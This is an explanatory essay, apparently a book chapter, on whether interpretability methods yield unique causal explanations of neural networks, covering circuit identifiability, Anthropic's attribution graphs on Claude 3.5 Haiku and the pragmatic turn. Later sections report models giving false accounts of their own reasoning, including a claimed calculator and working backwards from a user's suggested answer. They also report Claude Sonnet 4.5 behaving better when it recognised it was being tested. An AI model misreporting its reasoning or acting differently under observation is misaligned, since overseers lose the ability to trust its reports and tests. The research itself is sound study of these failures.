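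Counting these explanations exaggerates how much many of them differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. One of its neurons is a NAND gate ("not both") if activity above −0.003 counts as a 1, but a NOR gate ("neither") if only activity above 0.321 does. Its activity must therefore be lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when only one is, and highest when neither is. Similarly, h₁ in the invented network could be labelled "A or B" with a cut-off of 0.5 and "A and B" with one of 1.5. Such a neuron in effect counts the 1s, so each label leaves out part of what it does.

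An interchange intervention could distinguish the NOR label from the NAND label. Replacing the neuron's activity when one input is 1 with its activity when no input is 1 changes the value of a NOR gate but not of a NAND gate. But the search that started from circuits used no interchange interventions and required only that the gates be consistent with the neurons' activity.

The search that did use swaps was much more selective, and only 4 of 56 formulas for XOR passed for the same network. These four form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in that some variables have 0 and 1 reversed. For example, one formula uses a neuron for "A or B", and its partner uses the same neuron for "neither A nor B". Paired formulas predict the same result for every intervention, so they are not incompatible in the sense used for the postcode tree and the income rule.

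Other differences are real, since two different neurons in this network could each be matched to "A or B" with perfect IIA. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a similar general point, that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where a system represents each variable.

### A map flexible enough to fit anything

The trouble is worse if researchers can choose any alignment map they like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network, under five conditions:

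- the possible inputs are countable, as all texts are;
- each input produces its own distinct activity in every layer;
- for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to it;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are easy to meet. For instance, a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the condition about distinct activity, if we ignore rounding.

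The result holds because each pattern of activity identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute what the algorithm would do with that input, then produce a pattern of activity that leads the network to the required output. The algorithm is in the map, and the network supplies only a record of the input and a way to produce each output.

Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a bag to", where the answer is "Anna". Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. The maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent even on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map aligned it almost perfectly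 with the algorithm at every stage of training.

Measuring fidelity would expose the mistake in an untrained model, which can't do the task without swaps, but not in a trained model, because every algorithm for the task gives the right answers. Testing on new inputs is a better check. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, its IIA was low. They describe the map in their proof as "a form of extreme overfitting", because it fits particular cases and may not work for others.

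### Explanations as answers to chosen questions

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study and warns that methods for explaining neural networks produce similar results. Because it regards every explanation as a surrogate for answering causal questions, it asks researchers to state three things in advance:

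- μ, which questions the explanation should answer and how much each one counts;
- ℰ, which explanations they will consider;
- D, how they will measure the error in an answer.

The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

L(e) = E[D(q(C), S(q))], for questions q drawn from μ.

Here C is the network together with its usual inputs, q(C) is the true answer to the question q, and S(q) is the explanation's answer. A question can be about ordinary outputs or about what happens under an intervention. If the questions are interchange interventions, all equally likely, and each wrong answer has an error of 1, the risk is 1 minus the IIA.

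An explanation is identifiable if every other explanation in ℰ has a higher risk, except those that differ from it only in ways the researchers have agreed to ignore. Identifiability can fail in two main ways. In underspecification, the evidence is not enough to choose between explanations, as when the bank's analyst has only past decisions. In overdetermination, the network has several pathways, each enough to produce the behaviour on its own.

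*The Dead Salmons* illustrates overdetermination with a very small system. The input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output for every input, and so does a circuit with only B. Both circuits, like the full one, therefore have zero risk on ordinary inputs.

Now suppose we set A to 1 when X is 0. The output becomes 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it doesn't include A. Setting B to 1 refutes the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result, so the explanation is identifiable once the questions include these interventions.

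### Better tests and narrower maps

The example also shows the danger of choosing the simplest explanation. A alone and B alone are the simplest circuits that match the outputs, but they are equally simple, so simplicity can't decide between them, and both are wrong about some interventions. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring smaller circuits did not single out one explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) suggests that larger networks have the same problem. It proves that a task can have several faithful circuits that overlap very little, because a large network contains so many candidate circuits that some must produce nearly identical results. Simplicity is more useful against underspecification, where it rules out elaborate explanations that fit the data by chance.

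More varied interventions did help in the small system, but there the researchers knew which ones to try. Some interventions cannot find certain parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes what happens when a network has parallel pathways like A and B. If researchers corrupt one pathway during a normal run, nothing changes, so both pathways look irrelevant. If they restore one pathway during a corrupted run, the behaviour returns, so both look important. When parts must all work together, corrupting them one at a time finds all of them, but restoring them one at a time finds none. Two teams using different interventions could therefore report different circuits for the same network without either making an experimental error.

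Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied language models with about a billion weights. In one model, he selected 12 neurons that affected answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead over a wrong one by 27 per cent, while setting random neurons to zero did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals hardly changed the lead. The neurons were about equally active for every question, so they supplied a constant signal that the answer needed rather than information about any particular city. As with a lesion in the microprocessor, setting them to zero revealed a real dependence that was easy to misread.

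Yavuz then used two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. He copied in the activity of 12 neurons from a question about only the first step, which often changed the answer from "Paris" to "France". He tested all 4,096 subsets of these neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Such alternatives were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, though he chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. This is good evidence that redundancy also occurs outside toy networks.

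Restricting alignment maps to linear functions, which can rotate or stretch the activity but not bend it, avoids the worst of the problem that Sutter and colleagues found. With linear maps, the IIA of the largest Pythia model rose roughly in line with its ability to do the task, and was close to perfect only at the end of training. Linear maps could miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks are known to encode variables this way, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a nonlinearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

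Linear maps can still mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but its output connects to nothing. A linear map can combine this idle neuron with the activity that controls the verb. Swapping the combined coordinate between "the man" and "the woman" then changes "is" to "are", as if the subject's gender determined whether the verb was plural.

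Changing "man" to "woman" in the sentence itself would expose this mistake, because the verb would stay the same. But they also found such false features in real models performing grammar and two-digit addition tasks, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing an intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

### Comparisons with random networks

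*The Dead Salmons* recommends repeating an analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If the method does as well on those copies, its success on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the proposed mechanism.

Three experiments used probes, which are simple models that predict some piece of information from a layer's activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

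The last experiment tested whether a probe could predict the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's internal representations. The probe explained about 45 per cent of the variation in these coordinates using the model's word representations before any layer had processed them. Passing the word representations through layers with random weights lowered the figure to about 38 per cent. The trained layers instead raised it slightly, and by the final layers the difference from the random copies was clear. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond what its word representations contained, but much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

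These comparisons take little compute and would detect an alignment map that fits anything. We can't use them to choose between A and B in the small system, or between two circuits in a trained network that both do far better than circuits in random copies.

### Certainty about the score

Researchers usually estimate IIA from a sample of swaps. With 1,000 random swaps, a standard formula puts the true figure within about 4.3 percentage points of the estimate, with 95 per cent confidence. The formula no longer holds if researchers keep checking the result and stop when they like it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts methods that remain valid in that case and often need far fewer runs than simpler methods with the same guarantee.

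His tests show how much a score depends on the choice of interventions. He simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The simplified version agreed with the original in 99 per cent of tests when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being part of a swap, but in only 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. A claim of "99 per cent accuracy under intervention" therefore means little without a description of the interventions.

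Asiaee also tested circuits in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on the task of choosing the right name. Restoring the normal activity of three attention heads in a corrupted run recovered 96.4 per cent of normal performance, and restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2 per cent. The method could certify that both circuits recovered at least 90 per cent, so it doesn't determine which is the mechanism. Asiaee recognises this and says he has addressed the problem of estimation rather than identification.

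### Grouping equivalent explanations

If several explanations remain, researchers can report the whole set. For the small system, before anyone has intervened on A or B, they would report that either pathway may be responsible. Reporting the set is useful only if people know how its members differ. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Picking one at random could therefore mislead someone about what the network would do.

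In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to show that two networks work the same way without first describing how. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make altered copies of each network, changing only parts that do not matter for the task, and check whether a network's internal activity resembles that of its own copies more than that of the other network. If it does not, the two networks probably share an algorithm. Their score runs from 0 for networks that are easy to tell apart to 1 for indistinguishable networks.

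They first tried this on networks whose programs they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, converted them into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Four of the programs sort the list and two count duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting network paired with a counting network scored 0.01.

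On the task of choosing the right name, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The method can therefore help group explanations and extend a result from a small model to a larger one. It can't supply the explanation, and for the language models it relied on circuits that other researchers had already found.

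### Underdetermined or not causal?

Woodward's theory allows an effect to have more than one cause. In the small system, setting A to 1 can change the output, and so can setting B to 1, so both are causes. A affects the output, but it is false to say that A is what produces it. *The Dead Salmons* draws a similar distinction. A component's effect has one correct value, but that value doesn't show that the mechanism is located in that component.

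If an engineer removes A to stop an unwanted behaviour, B will continue to produce it. Similarly, in language models, backup attention heads sometimes become more active when researchers remove the main ones. Karimi wants researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, including the assumption that an intervention has not activated a dormant circuit.

Méloux and colleagues point out that people who care only about prediction and control may not need a unique explanation. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison suits formulas that differ only in whether a neuron represents "A or B" or its opposite, but not the circuits with only A and only B, which predict different results when someone sets A to 1.

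An explanation can therefore be causal even if other explanations also fit the network. Two explanations that agree about every intervention are the same causal explanation in different words. Two that each describe one of several real pathways are both true but incomplete. If two explanations disagree about an intervention that nobody has tried, at least one is wrong, and researchers can usually find out which by trying the intervention, since they can run a network as often as they like. An explanation is false if it passes the tests only because a very flexible map matches it to the network. Méloux and colleagues' totals do not separate these cases, so they are strong evidence that the usual tests are too weak, but poor evidence that small networks lack correct causal explanations.

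### The four questions

1. Does the explanation match the system's outputs? All 85 circuits in the XOR network do. An algorithm for choosing the right name does not match an untrained language model, even when its IIA is 100 per cent.
2. Does it predict interventions? The four formulas that passed predict every swap between ordinary inputs. The flexible maps did so for familiar names but mostly failed with new ones.
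3. Do incompatible rivals do as well? Often. With unrestricted maps, every algorithm for a task can pass. Linear maps, new inputs and more varied interventions eliminate many rivals, but no method guarantees that only one will remain.
4. How much behaviour does it leave out? A circuit can reproduce every output and still leave out a second pathway that would produce the same behaviour without it.

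## A large language model explained through a replacement model

Researchers could list every candidate explanation of an XOR network, but a commercial language model is far too large for that. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tried a method closer to the bank analyst's. Its researchers built a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and traced how the surrogate reached its answers. They then intervened on Haiku to test whether the surrogate was also a causal explanation, meaning that Haiku worked the same way.

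*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

### Features in place of neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. Its attention layers move information from one token's position to another. Between these layers, multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) use large numbers of neurons to process the information at each position.

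Single neurons are poor variables for an explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. This probably happens because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers try to undo this with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the activity at one point in the model as a sum of "features". The autoencoder has a huge number of features but uses only a few at a time, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas.

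An autoencoder only redescribes activity. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can take the MLP's place. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the activity at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the activity that enters layer ℓ, the features in that layer have the values

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ),

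where W_ℓ is a table of learned weights and JumpReLU turns every value below a threshold into 0. The transcoder's prediction of the MLP's output is then

ŷ_ℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ,

where each D is another table of learned weights. Training pushes ŷ_ℓ towards the MLP's real output and penalises the transcoder for using many features at once.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active at each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, where 0 would be a perfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model with transcoder features, and the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so that easy tokens did not inflate the figure. A surrogate that disagrees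 with its target half the time is still not a good one. The errors compound because each layer passes its own on to the next.

### The graph for one prompt

The researchers therefore build a separate, corrected replacement for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the transcoder's prediction error at every layer and position. They then add the missing amounts back as fixed quantities called error nodes. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine where each attention head gets its information, and hold them fixed.

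The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is no evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because the error nodes supply whatever its features fail to capture, however much that is. Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so nobody can trace where their contents came from.

Once the attention patterns and a few other quantities are fixed, the influences on each feature add up. If feature s has activity a_s and its connection to feature t has weight w, it contributes a_s × w to t. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with activity 4 is connected with weight 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.5 and an error node 0.3, the total input is 3.8, and the graph shows each source's contribution.

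Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program removes the parts that have little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The researchers then look at texts that activate each remaining feature, label the features by hand and group those that seem to have the same function. Anthropic calls the result an attribution graph.

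In one prompt, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a two-step inference and a shortcut at the same time.

### Testing the graph on Haiku

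This explanation so far describes only the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the corresponding activity in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and inserted the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

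The swap is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised "Dallas, therefore Austin" would not be expected to output the capital of California after a change to an intermediate state. On Woodward's theory, the activity labelled "Texas" is a cause of the answer, and the graph correctly shows how the answer depends on it.

Other tests gave mixed results. Haiku normally declines to say which sport an invented person called Michael Batkin plays. In the graph, this refusal comes from features for unfamiliar names and unanswerable questions. Activating features for known answers made Haiku name a random sport, as the graph implied. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal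 activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

The test method also guarantees some apparent confirmations. The researchers hold activity at its altered values up to a chosen layer, so any effects before that layer must agree with the graph. For this reason, they regard changes in Haiku's actual output as the most important evidence. In many tests they tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect, which makes it easier to show that a feature matters than to predict how much.

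Ameisen and colleagues checked the method more systematically on a larger set of interventions. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing features from the original model. When the researchers made the same change to the original model and the replacement, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later but diverged badly after several layers, especially in size. The graphs are therefore fairly good guides to what affects what, but they can't yet predict the result of an arbitrary intervention.

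### A transcoder that skips a step

A transcoder can also reproduce every output by a different route. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this with a network built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer works out whether each pair differs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

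where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The second layer combines the results into i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced both layers perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but it used no features in the second layer. Its first-layer features detected whole combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table, and wrote the final answer directly. When a and b are equal but c and d differ, i is 0. Intervening between the layers to set e to 1 changes i to 1 in the real network, but in the transcoder's circuit, e has no effect on i.

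The training penalty makes this kind of mistake more likely. Once a first-layer feature is active, letting it write to later layers adds less to the penalty than activating another feature in a later layer. The same work found signs of the problem in Gemma 2, a small Google language model. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the traced influence on the output came from the first two layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the influence was spread evenly across layers. The two methods also led to different explanations of how the model recites a software licence. This is only indirect evidence, because nobody knows the correct circuit for Gemma.

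For one prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found that the cross-layer graph had an average path of 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for single-layer transcoders. The shorter paths make the graph easier to read but, as the researchers point out, could also hide real interactions. In their example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers, and the shorter graph doesn't show this interaction.

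### How often a graph helps

Lindsey and colleagues estimate the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even those cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The fixed attention patterns cause many of the failures. When "Aunt" appears again in a text that has already mentioned "Aunt Sally", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as the answer.

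Error nodes can also hide almost all of a computation. Haiku refused a prompt that asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Auditors would particularly want to understand strange inputs like this one, and a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to handle them worst.

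The graphs also show only active features, although it can matter that a feature is inactive. Haiku answers the question about Michael Jordan partly because something has switched off its "can't answer" features. The researchers found this by comparing the prompt with the one about Michael Batkin, where those features were active.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is the easiest case to check, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature is active. For 36 + 59, the graph shows two main calculations happening side by side:

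- One is approximate. Features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to a feature for a total near 92.
- The other deals only with the last digits. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to a feature for totals ending in 5.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Haiku's answer.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. A network of this sort needs some such step, for a reason that takes only a line of algebra. Before the threshold, a feature's response to the pair (x, y) has the form p(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + k, so

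p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4).

A feature that detected totals of 5 directly would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then also be positive, so the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore has to recognise particular combinations first and then group them by total.

Interventions largely supported the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the approximate total. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, where adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92, so the pattern isn't exact. Suppressing the features for approximate size did not change the last-digit calculation.

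Haiku uses the same addition-table feature outside arithmetic. The feature becomes active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the journal's first volume appeared in 1960 and the year of volume 36 is therefore 36 + 1959 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The explanation holds in both arithmetic and this citation, so it has some of the invariance that the label "Donkey Kong transistor" lacked.

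Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but the graph contains no carrying step. The researchers also traced the longer conversation and found the same features as before.

One intervention is also evidence against carrying. If Haiku found the tens digit by carrying, disrupting the sum of 6 and 9 should spread its answers across the eighties and nineties. Instead, suppressing the feature for that sum spread them over only about five numbers, which fits an approximate total better. Replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2, whose sum needs no carry, would be a sharper test. The schoolbook method would then give 83, while the method in the graph would give 93.

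### When a model explains itself

Haiku's reply is also a post-hoc explanation, but unlike a decision tree or an attribution graph, it comes from the system being explained. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the reply was wrong because the model learned to explain addition and to perform it through separate processes. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, most of which people wrote about their own methods, and it learned to add through a process that rewarded correct answers. Its explanation therefore need not match how it adds.

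Many language models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model reads it as it continues. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases. In one, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working out the square root of 64, as in its written steps. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

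In the remaining case, a user asked for five times that cosine and suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. The graph shows it working backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. The researchers confirmed this by changing the suggested answer, and Haiku's "calculation" changed to reach the new number. With the square root, Haiku gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested. This last test required only new prompts, although the researchers learned from the graph what to look for.

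Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, measured the gap between the causes of models' answers and their stated reasons on a larger scale. He gave small open models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. He also gave three models the same questions without the sentence, and found that adding it raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When he asked four models to explain their answers, three mentioned the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth in 6.4 per cent.

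Most of these explanations fail as causal accounts because they give no hint that removing the sentence would often have changed the answer. It is harder to say whether the models used the expert's opinion internally while writing explanations that left it out. Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence of this in several ways. In the most promising case, he found a pattern of activity that predicted which option the expert had named, and altering the pattern changed what the model was likely to write next.

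He then repeated the procedure with the labels scrambled, so that the new pattern could not represent the expert's choice. Altering this new pattern still produced 61 to 76 per cent of the original effect, so most of that effect had nothing to do with the expert. A comparison with a random pattern of similar shape would not have revealed this. One model passed one of his tests, but the changes he compared in that test were unequal in size. He concludes that the models' internal use of the cue is "not established", though they may still use it.

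### People do it too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all said no when asked whether it could have affected their choice.

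Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by looking for a plausible cause, rather than by observing what went on in their minds. They noted that outsiders who only hear about a situation tend to give the same reasons as the people who were in it. Such explanations are right when the plausible cause is the real one. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is plausible in the same way, since it describes what a typical person would have done.

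In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, and then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. In the rest, they defended a choice they had not made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. The participants' explanations of false choices sounded much like their explanations of real ones, so a listener could not have told them apart, but this doesn't show that people's reasons are always invented.

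This applies to experts too. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami studied bail decisions in two London courts, where magistrates are supposed to consider many facts about the defendant and the offence. In 2003 she reported that a decision tree of about three questions, mainly on what the prosecution, the police or an earlier court had wanted, predicted 92 per cent of decisions in one court and 85 per cent in the other. This suggests the magistrates weighed much less than they were supposed to. But her tree, like ProPublica's model of COMPAS, is a surrogate fitted to records, and the prosecution may have opposed bail because of the same facts that persuaded the magistrates. The stocking experiment is better evidence because the experimenters had made the pairs identical.

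### Is it unfair to ask more of machines?

If people can't reliably say what caused their decisions, it may seem unfair to require AI to do so. The philosopher Zerilli gives the most careful version of this argument in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. He classes humans with deep neural networks, as systems that obey precise laws but whose workings nobody can follow. Yet courts and public offices routinely accept human explanations. A judge can say that she gave a light sentence because she believed the offender was sorry and she wanted to rehabilitate him, and nobody asks her to explain what her neurons did.

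Zerilli borrows an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as an agent that wants to win and knows the rules. An explanation in terms of beliefs and aims can be useful even if nothing inside the machine resembles a belief. Zerilli therefore argues that an explanation is often good enough for judging whether an automated decision is justified if it has roughly the form of a person's reasons and lets people track the system's behaviour. It need not be complete, or sometimes even faithful to how the system works.

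Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, also rejects the demand for complete transparency, but on different grounds. Oh argues that scientists can be justified in relying on a process they can't see into if it has proved reliable, and that they routinely learn from simplified models. Oh therefore accepts approximate explanations, provided that they suggest hypotheses and scientists test these in the world. Oh limits the defence to models that predict scientific data and deliberately excludes generative models, so it doesn't support a chatbot's account of its own reasoning.

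Zerilli could mean either of two things by tracking. If an explanation only has to fit past decisions, the rule "flag everyone from the south" tracks the invented risk score in 90 per cent of cases, but a defendant who moved house because of it would not lower their score. If an explanation has to show how decisions would change when the facts change, tracking is close to Woodward's requirement. Eftekharizadeh's models then fail by Zerilli's own standard, because the reasons they give sound like a person's but don't reveal that a different sentence at the top would have changed the answer.

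The evidence about people can also support the opposite conclusion. If magistrates don't know what causes their decisions, that is a reason to check them more carefully. Legal systems already do some of this through appeals and cross-examination, and employers accused of discrimination may have to respond to statistical evidence as well as give reasons. As Zerilli's argument requires, good reasons can justify a decision even if they played no part in causing it. But when someone complains that a bank refused her because of her race, the dispute is about the cause.

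An engineer can rerun a model on the same case with one fact changed, thousands of times and for very little money, but nobody can do this with a magistrate. Requiring the test only of the model is therefore not a double standard. A single model may also decide millions of cases, so one hidden cause can do harm on a larger scale than any individual magistrate could.

Zerilli is right that it is unreasonable to demand a complete account of every calculation, and nobody demands one from people. His argument is much weaker against the modest demand that an explanation be correct about the causes it includes.

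### The retreat from sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then asked whether they had practical uses. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of detecting users with harmful intentions. They trained detectors on harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on requests from other sources, including some with unfamiliar "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

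A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a model's raw activity, was almost perfect even on the new requests. A detector that used one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new requests. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

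The autoencoders did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar benefits from simpler methods. Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of autoencoder research. They still thought autoencoders were useful for exploring unexpected behaviour, but doubted that autoencoders or related tools such as transcoders would transform the field.

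This is evidence that the features are not a complete list of a model's concepts. It is weak evidence against causal explanation, since a probe that detects harmful requests doesn't explain anything either. The probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

By the end of 2025 the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Its leader, Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked out how a small network does modular addition, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the programme is probably dead.

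*A pragmatic vision for interpretability* cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example for future work to follow. Sonnet misbehaved 0 per cent of the time in Anthropic's existing safety tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers found a pattern of activity associated with that recognition and subtracted it during the tests, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They did this without a general account of how Sonnet works, using one variable that they could change, much like the high-level variables recommended in the weather analogy.

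The experiment is a useful causal test, but the scrambled labels in Eftekharizadeh's study show why its result needs careful interpretation. Subtracting a pattern can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to its label, so interpreting the result depends on comparisons with other patterns that change the model's activity by the same amount.

### After the retreat

Anthropic publicly released its tools for attribution graphs in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe versions by several groups for small open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. People outside Anthropic can now check the method. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features, which addresses the largest gap in the original method.

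*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey, shows how varied the field has become. It covers methods for comparing two versions of a model, for training networks with few connections to make them easier to read, and for having AI agents do the interpreting. It lists six research programmes, including complete understanding and the pragmatic approach. Barez and colleagues still find it unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch failures that ordinary testing misses, such as deliberate deception, and propose common standards for judging claims about mechanisms.

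Some newer methods train a language model to describe another model's internal activity in plain words. These methods are convenient, but they have the same problem as Haiku's account of addition. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the pragmatic approach, objects that the describing model can invent thoughts that the other model never had. Each description is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers can test only by intervening on the activity it describes.

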